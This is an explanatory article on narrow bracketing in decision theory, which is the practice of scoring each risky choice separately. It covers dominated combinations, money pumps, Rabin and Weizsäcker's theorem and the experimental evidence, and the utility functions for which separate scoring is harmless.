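# Utility functions that score each decision separately: time-inconsistency and exploitability

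## Scoring decisions one at a time and scoring the total

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person or a firm, should choose when it is unsure what will result. An agent usually faces many choices, such as whether to insure a house, change jobs or place a bet, and each has its own possible gains and losses. It can judge these decisions by their combined result, or judge each one separately.

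Separate scoring means evaluating each decision by its own possible gains and losses and ignoring the other decisions. Economists call it narrow bracketing. An agent with a cumulative utility instead scores the total result of all its decisions. Separate scoring takes much less thought, but *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that for all but a very restricted class of preferences, there is some simple pair of decisions in which it produces a combination plainly worse than another available one.

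### Gambles, utility and the independence axiom

A gamble attaches probabilities to outcomes. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise is a gamble, and so is $40 for certain. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent whose utility for a gain of x dollars is √x assigns 10 to $100, about 6.32 to $40 and 0 to nothing. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes the agent cautious.

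Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The ticket has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The $40 has a utility of √40 ≈ 6.32, so the agent takes the $40, even though the ticket pays $60 on average. The ticket's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent values as much as the gamble, is $36, because √36 = 6.

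Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four conditions on preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) restates. Any agent that meets all four chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Completeness requires that the agent can rank any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if it ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

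The remaining condition is the independence axiom, which matters most for sequences of decisions. For any gambles L₁, L₂ and L₃, and any probability p above 0 and up to 1:

L₁ is at least as good as L₂ if and only if (L₁ with probability p, otherwise L₃) is at least as good as (L₂ with probability p, otherwise L₃).

In words, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them unchanged. An expected utility maximiser complies because the mixing multiplies the expected utilities of L₁ and L₂ by the same p and then adds the same amount to both, which preserves their order.

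Many people who sound reasonable have preferences that don't fit expected utility theory. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of the theory, gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble could leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now either option could leave them with nothing. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. No utility function reproduces both preferences. If nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M), and the second requires ⅔u($1M) < ⅓u($3M). Multiplying the second inequality by 3/2 gives u($1M) < ½u($3M), which contradicts the first.

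### Where the utility function goes

Now suppose the √x agent faces two such choices at once, each between $40 for certain and a ticket with a 60% chance of $100. The two tickets have independent draws, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the agent receives from the two choices.

A separate scorer applies a function v to the result of each decision. It picks the option with the higher expected v(x₁) in one decision and the option with the higher expected v(x₂) in the other, which is equivalent to maximising the sum of the two expectations. An agent with a cumulative utility applies a function U to the sum of the results and maximises the expectation of U(x₁ + x₂).

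Let v and U both be the square root. The separate scorer takes $40 twice, because 6.32 beats 6 each time. The agent that scores the total gives $80 for certain a score of √80, or 8.94. Two tickets give a 36% chance of $200, a 48% chance of $100 and a 16% chance of nothing, for a score of 9.89. One ticket and a certain $40 score 9.63. So this agent takes both tickets, the opposite of the separate scorer's choices, even though the function and the offers are the same. Holding two tickets cuts the chance of ending with nothing from 40% to 16%, and scoring each ticket separately leaves this out.

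A more cautious agent could look at the totals and still want the sure $80, so taking $40 twice is not absurd. But by its own square-root measure of the total, this agent has settled for 8.94 when it could have had 9.89. Rabin and Weizsäcker expect losses like this to be typical of separate scoring, even where the result is not worse on every measure.

All of this assumes that the winnings from each decision are added together. Expected utility theory, read strictly, already includes this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a monetary outcome must technically describe the agent's total fortune, though writers often leave out whatever a decision does not change. An agent that scores each decision separately can therefore obey all four axioms within every decision and still do badly overall, because it treats parts of outcomes as whole outcomes.

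An agent can also do a bit of both. Rabin and Weizsäcker take over a formula from earlier work by Barberis, Huang and Thaler, which for two decisions reads

w · E[u(x₁ + x₂)] + (1 − w) · (E[u(x₁)] + E[u(x₂)])

E stands for expectation and w is the weight on the total. At w = 0 the agent scores each decision separately, and as w approaches 1 it comes to care only about the total. In the ticket example, where u is again the square root, the agent takes the $40 both times if w is below about 0.32. It takes $40 once and one ticket if w is between there and about 0.55, and both tickets if w is higher.

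### Three meanings of "non-cumulative"

Separate scoring is not the only way to depart from a utility on the total. The label "non-cumulative" can cover three quite different rules:

- **(a)** The agent scores each decision alone, by its own result.
- **(b)** The agent scores the whole history, but not by adding up its parts, and then takes the expectation of that score. Someone who values a holiday by its best day does this.
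- **(c)** The agent adds up all the results, but judges the probability distribution of the total by something other than an expectation. It might go by the median, roughly the highest total that it has at least an even chance of reaching.

The two ticket decisions are enough to distinguish these rules. The table gives the score of each combination under an example of each rule, with the expected utility of the total for comparison.

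| Combination | (a) Sum of separate √ scores | (b) Expected best single result | (c) Median total | Expected √ of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 twice | **12.65** | $40 | $80 | 8.94 |
| One of each | 12.32 | $76 | **$140** | 9.63 |
| Two tickets | 12.00 | **$84** | $100 | **9.89** |

The rules do not all select the same combination. The best-moment rule agrees with the cumulative rule in this case, but it does so because a second ticket gives the agent another chance at $100. It gives the same score whether the agent wins once or twice.

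The rules also differ in how they relate to expected utility theory. An agent of type (b) still maximises expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors let an outcome include any fact about the agent's situation that matters to it, and the best day of a holiday is such a fact. So (b) respects the independence axiom, provided the outcomes are whole histories. An agent of type (c) does not maximise expected utility and, in general, violates the axiom. Hammond's 1988 proof that agents who do not maximise expected utility will, over time, be either inconsistent or guided by something besides consequences bears on (c), while Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem is about (a). Because all three rules go by the same name, it's easy to forget that an objection to one needs a fresh argument before it counts against another.

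### Dominated combinations, reversals and money pumps

When an agent makes a series of decisions over time, we should evaluate its policy. A policy is a complete plan that specifies a choice at every point the agent might reach, including after each possible outcome of a chance event.

An agent is time-inconsistent if it prefers one plan now but later prefers to depart from it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes an agent who wants to save for a decent retirement but, as each opportunity to save comes close, would rather spend the money on one more trivial indulgence.

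A naive chooser ignores its future reversals and sets off on whichever policy looks best now. A sophisticated chooser predicts its reversals and plans around them. A resolute chooser carries out the original plan regardless. The usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* works through, is Ulysses, who would most like to hear the Sirens freely and then sail home. A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and ends up staying on their island. A sophisticated one has the crew tie him to the mast. (Resolute choice gives Ulysses no different advice, on this account, because the song changes what he wants. Its defenders mostly have in mind agents whose preferences break the independence axiom.)

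*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes naive choosers from myopic ones, though some writers use the terms interchangeably. A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make, which is close to separate scoring. A naive chooser differs from a separate scorer because it compares whole policies, but it wrongly assumes that it will follow through on the one it chooses.

Three different things can go wrong for these agents.

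The agent may end up with a dominated combination of choices. A choice is dominated if an available alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. For example, a 60% chance of $100 dominates a 50% chance of $100, and anyone who prefers more money to less should want the 60% chance, however they feel about risk. A separate scorer with that preference never takes a dominated option within a single decision, so the dominance appears only in the combined results. This can happen even when the agent makes both decisions at the same time, with no earlier plan to abandon. The agent also need not end up poorer than it began, only worse off than it could have been.

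Time-inconsistency is a conflict between an agent's preferences at two different times, and the outcome need not be dominated. The would-be saver ends up with a smaller pension but more indulgences, so he hasn't simply lost money. Sometimes there is a clear loss, though nobody profits from it. Ulysses, for example, gets home but suffers a humiliation he could have avoided if he had been able to trust himself.

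A money pump is a series of trades, known in advance, after which the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. Refusing every offer would have left the agent better off for certain, so an agent that is pumped has also made a dominated series of choices. An agent can make a dominated series of choices without being pumped, because two decisions can combine badly even when there is no trader to collect the difference. An agent whose preferences never change can still be pumped if those preferences run in a circle. *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each step up. He starts with C and $100, trades to B, then to A, then back to C, and ends up with C and $97.

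Alex's loss is not strictly a money pump, because he doesn't know about the offers in advance. The definition includes the words "known in advance" because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. If Alex had known about all three offers, he would have stopped partway, but *Money-Pump Arguments* constructs other sequences that exploit even an agent who looks ahead. It also treats giving an exploiter something for nothing as a separate problem from merely making a series of choices that one likes less than another available series. It argues that if choosing a less-liked series were always a sign of irrationality, some clearly rational preferences would count as irrational in certain cases where the offers never end.

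## Two separate choices that combine into a worse result

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put two decisions on one sheet of paper and asked people to read both before choosing. One decision offered only gains and the other only losses:

- A: gain $240 for certain, or B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing.
- C: lose $750 for certain, or D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing.

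Most people took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reproduces the original figures, in which only 16% chose B, 87% chose D, and 73% chose both A and D. These stakes were hypothetical, but Rabin and Weizsäcker report that 60% still chose A and D when Tversky and Kahneman used small real payoffs.

Adding up the results gives:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
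|---|---|---|
| A and D (the popular one) | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

The chances are the same, and B and C together pay $10 more in each column, so they dominate A and D. When Tversky and Kahneman combined the options for people and offered them the two rows of this table, everyone chose B and C.

(B and D have separate draws, so B might fail on an occasion when D would have turned out well. That doesn't matter here. Each combination contains just one gamble, and dominance compares the chances of reaching each total, not the luck of a particular draw.)

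Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier, predicts the popular pattern because it describes people as avoiding risk when they face gains and seeking it when they face losses. B is worth $250 on average, so someone who takes the sure $240 gives up $10 to avoid the risk. C and D both lose $750 on average, so someone who picks D takes on a risk without any compensation. B is D with $1,000 added to each outcome, so the typical subject gave up $10 to avoid the same risk that they accepted in the other decision.

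### Why a small change in caution is enough

The example involves a switch from caution to risk-seeking when gains turn into losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem shows that separate choices can combine into a worse result without this switch, and even without losses.

The assumptions about the agent are very weak. It can rank any two gambles, always prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for every gamble. It need not maximise expected utility. It applies the same preferences to each decision separately, and the gambles in different decisions are independent.

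Let CE(L) be the certainty equivalent of a gamble L, and let L + c be the same gamble with a fixed sum c added to every outcome. The theorem is that if CE(L + c) differs from CE(L) + c for even one gamble and one sum, then there is a pair of decisions, each between a gamble and a sure amount, in which the agent chooses a dominated combination.

The proof constructs the pair. Suppose that adding c raises the certainty equivalent by more than c, so that CE(L + c) = CE(L) + c + d, with d above zero. Choose an amount e that is less than half of d, and offer the agent these two decisions:

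- L, or a sure CE(L) + e.
- L + c, or a sure CE(L + c) − e.

The agent takes the sure amount instead of L, because it is slightly more than L is worth to it. It takes the gamble L + c, because the sure amount there is slightly too low. Its total is then

CE(L) + e + L + c.

If it had made the opposite choice in both decisions, its total would have been

L + CE(L + c) − e = L + CE(L) + c + d − e.

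Both totals consist of the gamble L plus a fixed sum. The combination the agent turned down has a fixed sum that is larger by d − 2e, so it dominates the one the agent chose. We can bring the loss as close to d as we like by making e small enough.

If adding c raises the certainty equivalent by less than c (d is negative), the same trick works with the small adjustments reversed. The sure alternative to L is set slightly below L's certainty equivalent, and the sure alternative to L + c slightly above that of L + c. The agent gambles on L, takes the sure amount in place of L + c, and again ends up worse off.

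Tversky and Kahneman's pair has this second form, with D as L and $1,000 as c, so B is D plus $1,000. People who preferred D to a sure loss of $750 valued D at more than −$750. People who preferred $240 to B valued B at less than $240. For people who made both choices, adding $1,000 to D therefore raised its certainty equivalent by less than $990, which is why their choices together could leave them $10 worse off than the two options they rejected.

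Rabin and Weizsäcker state the result in terms of the risk premium, which is how much the agent would give up, on average, to avoid the risk. It equals the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. Adding c to every payoff raises the average by c, so the certainty equivalent also rises by c only if the risk premium stays the same. An agent that will pay more to avoid a risk in one decision than in another can end up paying a high price in the first while refusing to pay a lower price in the second.

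### A cautious agent that only faces gains

This can happen even to an ordinary risk-averse agent. Suppose the agent scores the result x of each decision by v(x) = ln(1000 + x), as if it had $1,000 before each one. It is always risk-averse, but less so when the amounts are larger.

Let L be an even chance of nothing or $1,000. Its expected score is ½ ln 1000 + ½ ln 2000 = ln √(1000 × 2000) ≈ ln 1,414, so its certainty equivalent is about $414. For L + 1000, an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, the same calculation gives √(2000 × 3000) ≈ 2,449 and a certainty equivalent of about $1,449. Adding $1,000 raises the certainty equivalent by about $1,035.

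Suppose the agent chooses between $420 and L in one decision, and between $1,445 and L + 1000 in the other. It takes the $420 because it values L at only $414, and it takes L + 1000 because it values that at $1,449. Its total is $1,420 or $2,420, with equal chances. If it had taken L and the $1,445 instead, its total would have been $1,445 or $2,445, with the same chances, so it has lost $25.

The $25 is the difference between two prices for avoiding a risk of the same size. L pays $500 on average, so the agent gave up $80 to avoid the risk when it accepted $420. L + 1000 pays $1,500 on average, and there the agent refused to give up $55 to avoid the risk.

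The last column gives the sure total that this agent would find as good as each combination if it applied its logarithm once, to the total of both decisions.

| Combination | Possible totals | Equivalent sure total |
|---|---|---|
| $420 and $1,445 | $1,865 | $1,865 |
| $420 and L + 1000 (its actual choice) | $1,420 or $2,420 | $1,877 |
| L and $1,445 | $1,445 or $2,445 | $1,902 |
| L and L + 1000 | $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000 | $1,913 |

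An agent that scored the total would take both gambles, since they partly offset each other. Measured against that choice, the separate scorer loses about $36, more than the $25 loss measured by dominance. Rabin and Weizsäcker concentrate on dominance because choosing a dominated combination is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less.

Independent draws make the theorem harder to prove. If the gambles can share a draw, almost any attitude to risk will lead an agent that scores each decision separately to a worse combined result. Suppose an agent values an even chance of $100 at $45. It must choose between $46 and a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and separately between $46 and a bet that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. It takes $46 both times and ends up with $92, when the two bets together would have paid exactly $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker trace the general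 version of this point to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. They regard independent gambles as the more telling case, because most risks people face have little to do with one another, and ignoring an unrelated decision seems much more innocent.

The theorem applies to every agent except one whose certainty equivalent always rises one for one when a fixed amount is added to every outcome. For an expected utility maximiser, this means having constant absolute risk aversion. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that a single bad pair is enough to make a whole collection of decisions dominated, since the agent could reverse its choices in that pair and leave everything else alone, but they don't claim that agents will often meet such a pair.

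### How much the agent can lose

In the logarithmic example, different choices of the sure amounts could have cost the agent up to about $35. A different gamble or a larger shift might cost it more. For expected utility maximisers with a smooth, increasing v, Rabin and Weizsäcker give a lower bound on the worst loss that a single pair of decisions can cause.

The bound depends on how far v is from constant absolute risk aversion. The functions with that property have the form f(x) = α − β·exp(−rx), where α, β and r are constants, together with straight lines as a limiting case. Fix a range of payoffs and define

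K = the smallest value, over all such f, of max |v⁻¹(y) − f⁻¹(y)|,

where the maximum is over all the utility levels y that v reaches in the range. Here v⁻¹(y) is the amount of money that gives utility y. On a graph with money along the bottom, K is what remains of the widest sideways gap between v and f when f fits v as closely as it can. Because the gap is sideways, K is an amount of money.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that, for any amount below K, some pair of decisions with payoffs in the chosen range makes the separate scorer lose more than that amount. The proof starts from the closest-fitting f. The gap between v and this f must reach its maximum, K, at four or more points, with v alternately above and below f, since otherwise a slightly different f would fit better. Among gambles between alternate points, one therefore has a risk premium 2K larger than f would give, and another has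 a premium 2K smaller. But f gives a gamble the same premium wherever it is shifted. From these gambles, Rabin and Weizsäcker construct two candidates and show that shifting at least one of them changes its premium under v by K. By the earlier theorem, this change leads to a loss.

K grows as the range of payoffs widens, and for most of the utility functions that economists use, it grows without limit. Rabin and Weizsäcker caution that people are less likely to consider a decision in isolation when a lot of money depends on it. For more modest payoffs, between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500, they calculated that K was $183.40 for the average preferences they estimated from a survey.

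The mixed agent of the previous section, which puts weight w on the total and the rest on separate scores, can still choose a dominated combination. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that if u is smooth and does not have constant absolute risk aversion, then for every w below 1 there is a pair of decisions, each between an even-chance gamble and a sure amount, that leads the agent to one. The result puts no lower bound on the loss, so an agent with w very close to 1 might only ever lose pennies.

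### Testing the prediction with real and imaginary money

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's pair of choices at University College London with 190 participants, most of them students. In the main version, 53 people each made two choices, one between gaining £2.40 for certain and a 25% chance of gaining £10, and the other between losing £7.50 for certain and a 75% chance of losing £10. The experimenters added gains to, and subtracted losses from, a £22 fee for turning up. They had announced the fee by email a day earlier so that participants might already think of the money as theirs and feel any deduction as a loss.

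In this version, 28% chose the dominated pair, A and D. Only 11% chose B and C, and 40% gambled both times. When another group made the same choices without real payment, 34% chose A and D, which was not a statistically significant difference. With imaginary stakes a hundred times larger, 54% chose A and D. Another group of 45 chose for real money among the four combinations, with the totals worked out for them, and none chose A and D.

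That last result is the best evidence that separate scoring causes the mistake. The stakes and chances were the same as in the main version, and the only change was that the experimenters had already done the adding up.

The same paper reports a survey of a representative sample of Americans, who made hypothetical choices for larger amounts. The survey included the original pair of decisions and three new pairs. In each pair, the dominated combination is the sure amount in the first decision and the gamble in the second. The gambles in the new pairs all have even odds.

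| First decision | Second decision | Average loss | Chose the dominated pair | Chose it with the totals in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240, or 25% chance of $1,000 | −$750, or 75% chance of −$1,000 | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| $0, or −$500 / +$600 | −$500, or −$1,000 / $0 | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| $1,500, or $1,000 / $2,100 | −$500, or −$1,000 / $0 | $50 | 50% | – |
| $850, or $100 / $1,600 | −$650, or −$1,550 / +$100 | $75 | 40% | 3% |

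In the second row, the dominated pair gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, while the alternative gives an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Yet 29% of people chose the dominated pair even when they could see both totals. Separate scoring can't explain that, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation. So some of the 50% who chose it when the decisions were separate were probably making a different mistake.

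In the third row, every possible total is a gain, so a person who scored the total would gamble in the second decision only if they liked taking risks with gains. Few people do, but 67% took that gamble.

Rabin and Weizsäcker used the survey to estimate how common it is to score decisions separately. They compared two groups who faced the same 16 possible combinations of choices, divided into decisions in different ways. From this they calculate that people who score the total and prefer more money could account for at most 33% of the choices, however much their attitudes to risk varied. They also fitted a statistical model with two types of people who share one utility function. One type applies it to each decision, and the other applies it to the total. The model's best estimate is that 89% of people score decisions separately.

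The shared utility function is a strong assumption, since people differ in how they feel about risk, but letting the two types have different utility functions barely changed the estimate. A model in which no one scores decisions separately correctly predicts only 48.6% of the choices, compared with 44.6% for random guessing and 63.3% for a model in which everyone does.

### Later tests of separate scoring

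A person who chooses A and D is not scoring the total. But Ellis and Freeman point out that experiments of this kind cannot test whether people treat each decision as if it were the only one. The experiments also reveal little about anyone who chooses differently. Someone who gambles both times might be scoring each decision separately or might just like gambling.

So Ellis and Freeman designed decisions with many more options. In one experiment, 99 students divided tokens between two assets. One asset paid out if a die landed on 1 to 3, and the other if it landed on 4 to 6. Some rounds had two parts, whose payoffs were added together. In one of these rounds, the first part gave people 10 tokens, worth $1 each in the low-number asset or $1.20 each in the high-number asset. The second part gave them 16 tokens, worth $1 each in either asset.

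Suppose someone splits the tokens evenly between the two assets in each part. They'll receive $13 if the die lands low and $14 if it lands high. They could instead put all 10 tokens from the first part into the high-number asset, which pays $12 if the die lands high. Of the 16 tokens in the second part, they could put 13 into the low-number asset and 3 into the high-number asset. They would then still receive $13 if the die lands low, but $15 if it lands high. The even split looks prudent in each part, but it buys some of the low-number asset in the first part, where it is more expensive relative to the high-number asset than it is in the second.

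This design can identify both kinds of agent. Some of the same parts appeared in several rounds. A person who scores each part separately should choose the same way each time, whatever else is in the round. A person who scores the total should choose the same total whenever the available totals allow it, and should never accept a total like $13 or $14 when $13 or $15 is available.

Few people passed the tests for scoring the total. Only 8% avoided a dominated choice across the two rounds that could reveal one, even allowing for one small slip. In an experiment where 102 students divided money between two strangers, the figure was 12%. In the published 2024 version, Ellis and Freeman find that 40% to 43% of people in each of their three experiments were consistent with separate scoring, and 0% to 16% with scoring the total.

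That leaves a large group who fit neither rule exactly. To classify them, Ellis and Freeman looked for the rule that came closest, giving less credit to rules that allow a wide range of behaviour. On this basis, 74% of people score separately, 13% score the total and 6% do something in between. The mixed rule with a weight w seems to describe very few people, though it may be a convenient formula.

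A single decision about dividing money between strangers can be misleading. In one part of one round, people divided $16 into $6.80 and $9.20 on average, which looks like mild indifference to fairness. Ellis and Freeman found that people who scored each part separately had divided the $16 almost equally. People who scored the total had given $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other, then $0 and $12 in the other part, so that each stranger received $14 overall. Both groups cared about equality, either within each part or across the two.

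In the remaining experiment, people bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a known formula converted the purchases into money, so the experimenters knew what each person should want without having to infer anyone's tastes. People who scored each decision separately earned $1.34 less, on average, than those who scored the total.

Separate scoring also affects decisions about work. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) hired people online to decode sequences of letters. One group chose between decoding 15 sequences for $6 and 30 sequences for a higher payment. Another group had to decode 15 sequences for a basic $2, then chose between an additional $4 for no more work and a larger additional payment for 15 more sequences. The options were identical for both groups in total work and total pay.

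In one comparison, the group that saw the totals wanted at least $2.88 more, on average, to do 15 more sequences. The group that saw only the extras wanted $2.07. People who are tired after 15 sequences should ask for more to do the next 15, and the second group seems to have forgotten this tiredness. A third group, which had no required work, wanted $2.31. If people ignore the required work entirely, the second and third groups should ask for the same amount. The difference between them was only weakly significant.

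Neither group made a dominated choice, since a worker may reasonably want $2.07 or $2.88 for the same work, but the same person can't reasonably want both. Across the comparisons, how the options were presented changed the average amount workers demanded by 13% to 28%.

### Is it too much work to consider everything together?

The obvious defence of scoring each decision separately is that nobody has time to score every combination. Thirty yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more than a billion ways, and a person makes far more than thirty in a lifetime.

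Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, makes this defence precise. He models the agent as a computer program that receives a description of its options and returns a choice. The program counts as tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description. This standard permits many programs that would be far too slow to use in practice, but it rules out a program that has to search through all the combinations, since their number doubles with each new yes-or-no decision.

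Camara then considers agents that maximise expected utility and don't care which decision a given result comes from. He proves that, if P ≠ NP, such an agent can be tractable only if it behaves like a separate scorer, with a utility that is a sum of scores, one for each decision. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though a proposed answer can be checked quickly.

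An agent that cares about its total income can score each decision separately and add up the scores only if its utility is a straight-line function of that total, which makes it indifferent to risk. An agent whose utility is the square root or logarithm of its total income has no fast way to find its best combination of choices in every possible situation, so it would be unfair to call it irrational when it fails to.

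But the theorem doesn't make A and D a good choice, because a person who chooses them still has $10 less to spend. Camara counts an agent as rational if it maximises the expectation of some utility function over the whole list of results. The sum of v(x₁) and v(x₂) is such a function, so choosing A and D is rational by this standard. Camara notes that such utility functions may treat a dollar from one source as different from a dollar from another.

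The theorem also concerns what happens as the number of decisions grows. Camara states that tractability does not restrict any single set of options, because a program could have memorised the right answer to it. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had just four combinations to compare. Fallucchi and Kaufmann argue that their workers had even less to do, since they only needed to add 15 to 15 and $2 to the payment on offer, and conclude that the effort saved cannot justify the mistake.

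The evidence on how people behave also fits poorly with the idea that the arithmetic is too hard. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey, people who were better at mathematics were no more likely to score the total. In follow-up experiments online, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both parts of a decision. More people did, but this had little effect on how many scored the total. In one version, about a quarter of those who scored the parts separately had looked at enough information to score the total. In the shopping version, a similar share had used a calculator to find the payoff from purchases that were possible only by combining the two parts.

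A better version of the defence concerns habits. Most decisions don't interact in any way that matters, so checking every pair would waste a lot of time. A habit of treating decisions separately might be worth having even though it sometimes fails, and an experiment designed to make it fail would not show otherwise. The small stakes support this argument, since the dominated pair cost people only 10 pence when they played for real money in London. But the mistake became more common when the imaginary stakes were a hundred times larger, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if people were saving their effort for decisions that mattered.

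Another defence is that people care about gains and losses as news. On this view, which Rabin developed with the economist Botond Kőszegi, learning of a small loss hurts even if it makes no real difference to what a person can afford. It could then be rational to consider risks separately when their results arrive at different times. But Rabin and Weizsäcker's subjects learned all their results at once, so they did not get separate news about each decision. Rabin and Weizsäcker therefore call the choices errors, as did Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, who introduced the term "choice bracketing" in 1999.

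Even when the best combination of choices is too hard to compute, scoring each choice separately may not be the best shortcut. Camara shows that for many goals, no tractable agent that obeys the expected utility axioms can guarantee itself any fixed fraction of the best achievable result, however small. Other fast methods can guarantee a substantial fraction, such as a half, but they break the axioms. An agent with one of these goals therefore does better by its own standards if it is willing to look inconsistent.

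Avoiding the mistake described in this section takes much less work than finding the best combination. Thirty decisions form only 435 pairs, and if each decision has two options, each pair has four combinations to compare. An agent that checked them all could still miss a problem that involves three or more decisions, but it would never give up $10 on a pair like Tversky and Kahneman's.

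## Utility functions for which separate scoring does no harm

Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem does not apply to expected utility maximisers with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility is either linear or exponential. It assumes that the gambles are independent and their results add up. Other utility functions are safe when results multiply, as they do for someone who repeatedly stakes part of their wealth. In all these cases, one choice must not change the options or odds in another decision.

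### When results add up

An agent with linear utility values each gamble at its average payoff. For any two gambles X and Y,

E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y],

so picking the highest average in each decision also gives the highest average total. This holds even if both gambles depend on the same event.

An agent with exponential utility scores a total of x dollars as −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more caution. It therefore wants the expectation of exp(−ax) to be as small as possible. If X and Y are independent,

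E[exp(−a(X + Y))] = E[exp(−aX)] × E[exp(−aY)].

Both factors are positive, so the agent minimizes the product by minimizing each factor. A separate scorer with the same function also minimizes each factor. The two agents score the combination differently, because one multiplies the factors and the other adds them, but they make the same choices.

An exponential agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble X is −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)], and the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. With a = 0.001, an even chance of $1,000 is worth about $380 to the agent, and ten independent gambles like it are worth about $3,800. The square-root agent preferred $40 to one ticket but preferred two tickets to $80. An exponential agent that prefers a sure amount to one gamble always prefers ten times that amount to ten independent copies of the gamble.

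### Two bets on the same coin

The exponential agent's safety depends on the bets being independent. Suppose one bet pays $110 if a coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails, while another bet on the same toss pays $110 on tails and loses $100 on heads. Anyone who takes both gains $10 for certain.

An exponential scorer with a = 0.01 gives each bet an expected exp(−ax) of

½(e^(−1.1) + e^(1)) ≈ 1.526.

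Refusing gives e⁰ = 1, which is lower and therefore better, so the agent refuses both bets. It regards each as equivalent to losing about $42. If the bets were independent, taking both would give 1.526² ≈ 2.33, and refusing them would be right. But taking both actually gives e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, so the agent would take both if it scored the total.

A linear scorer values each bet at $5 and accepts both. An exponential scorer whose coefficient a is below about 0.0009 would also accept both, but it would refuse them if we lowered the $110 close enough to $100. Any risk-averse agent will refuse a bet whose odds are only slightly in its favour, so if it is offered both sides of such a bet, it gives up a sure gain. A risk-seeking agent will accept both sides of a slightly unfavourable bet and lose money for certain. When payoffs add and gambles may depend on the same random draw, only linear utility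 makes separate scoring safe.

### When results multiply

An investor who puts wealth W₀ through a series of proportional returns r₁, r₂, …, rₙ ends with

Wₙ = W₀(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + rₙ).

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

E[ln Wₙ] = ln W₀ + E[ln(1 + r₁)] + … + E[ln(1 + rₙ)].

An investor with logarithmic utility can therefore maximise each term separately. It can choose what share of its wealth to stake without knowing how much it has, and this holds even if the returns are not independent.

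Under power utility, the score is W^γ/γ, where γ can be any number except zero. Linear utility has γ = 1, the square root has γ = ½ (up to a constant multiple), and negative values of γ give more caution than the logarithm. The expected score contains the expectation of a product of terms (1 + rₜ)^γ, which factorises if the returns are independent. The investor can then choose each share separately, just as the exponential agent could choose each gamble.

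In the two-sided coin example, the harm from separate scoring depends on whether results add or multiply. Someone with $1,000 and logarithmic utility refuses each bet, because its certainty equivalent, √(1,110 × 900) ≈ $999.50, is less than $1,000. If the payoffs add, refusing both bets forgoes a sure $10. If each bet instead gains 11% or loses 10%, with the second percentage applied to what remains after the first, taking both leaves 1,000 × 1.11 × 0.90 = $999 for certain, so refusing them is right. A linear scorer would lose $1 by accepting both, since each has an average return of 0.5%.

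| Utility | Results add | Results multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Always safe | Safe if independent |
| Exponential | Safe if independent | Not safe in general |
| Logarithmic | Not safe in general | Always safe |
| Other power functions | Not safe in general | Safe if independent |

Economists have studied this mainly by asking when an investor with a distant goal can choose each period's portfolio as if that period were the last. Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, answered this for independent returns. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* generalises his result without assuming that the investor is risk-averse. Only logarithmic and power utility (including linear) allow this shortcut when returns in different periods are independent, and only logarithmic utility allows it when they are correlated.

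Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, show how badly separate scoring can fail for a power utility. An investor can bet any share of its wealth, repeatedly and at even money, on a coin of unknown bias. It initially considers every bias equally likely, so it thinks it has an even chance of winning the first toss. With square-root utility, it should bet nothing if there is only one toss, but 97.3% of its wealth on the first toss if there are 14. If it loses that toss, it will think the odds are two to one against it on the next, but should still bet 11.7% of its remaining wealth.

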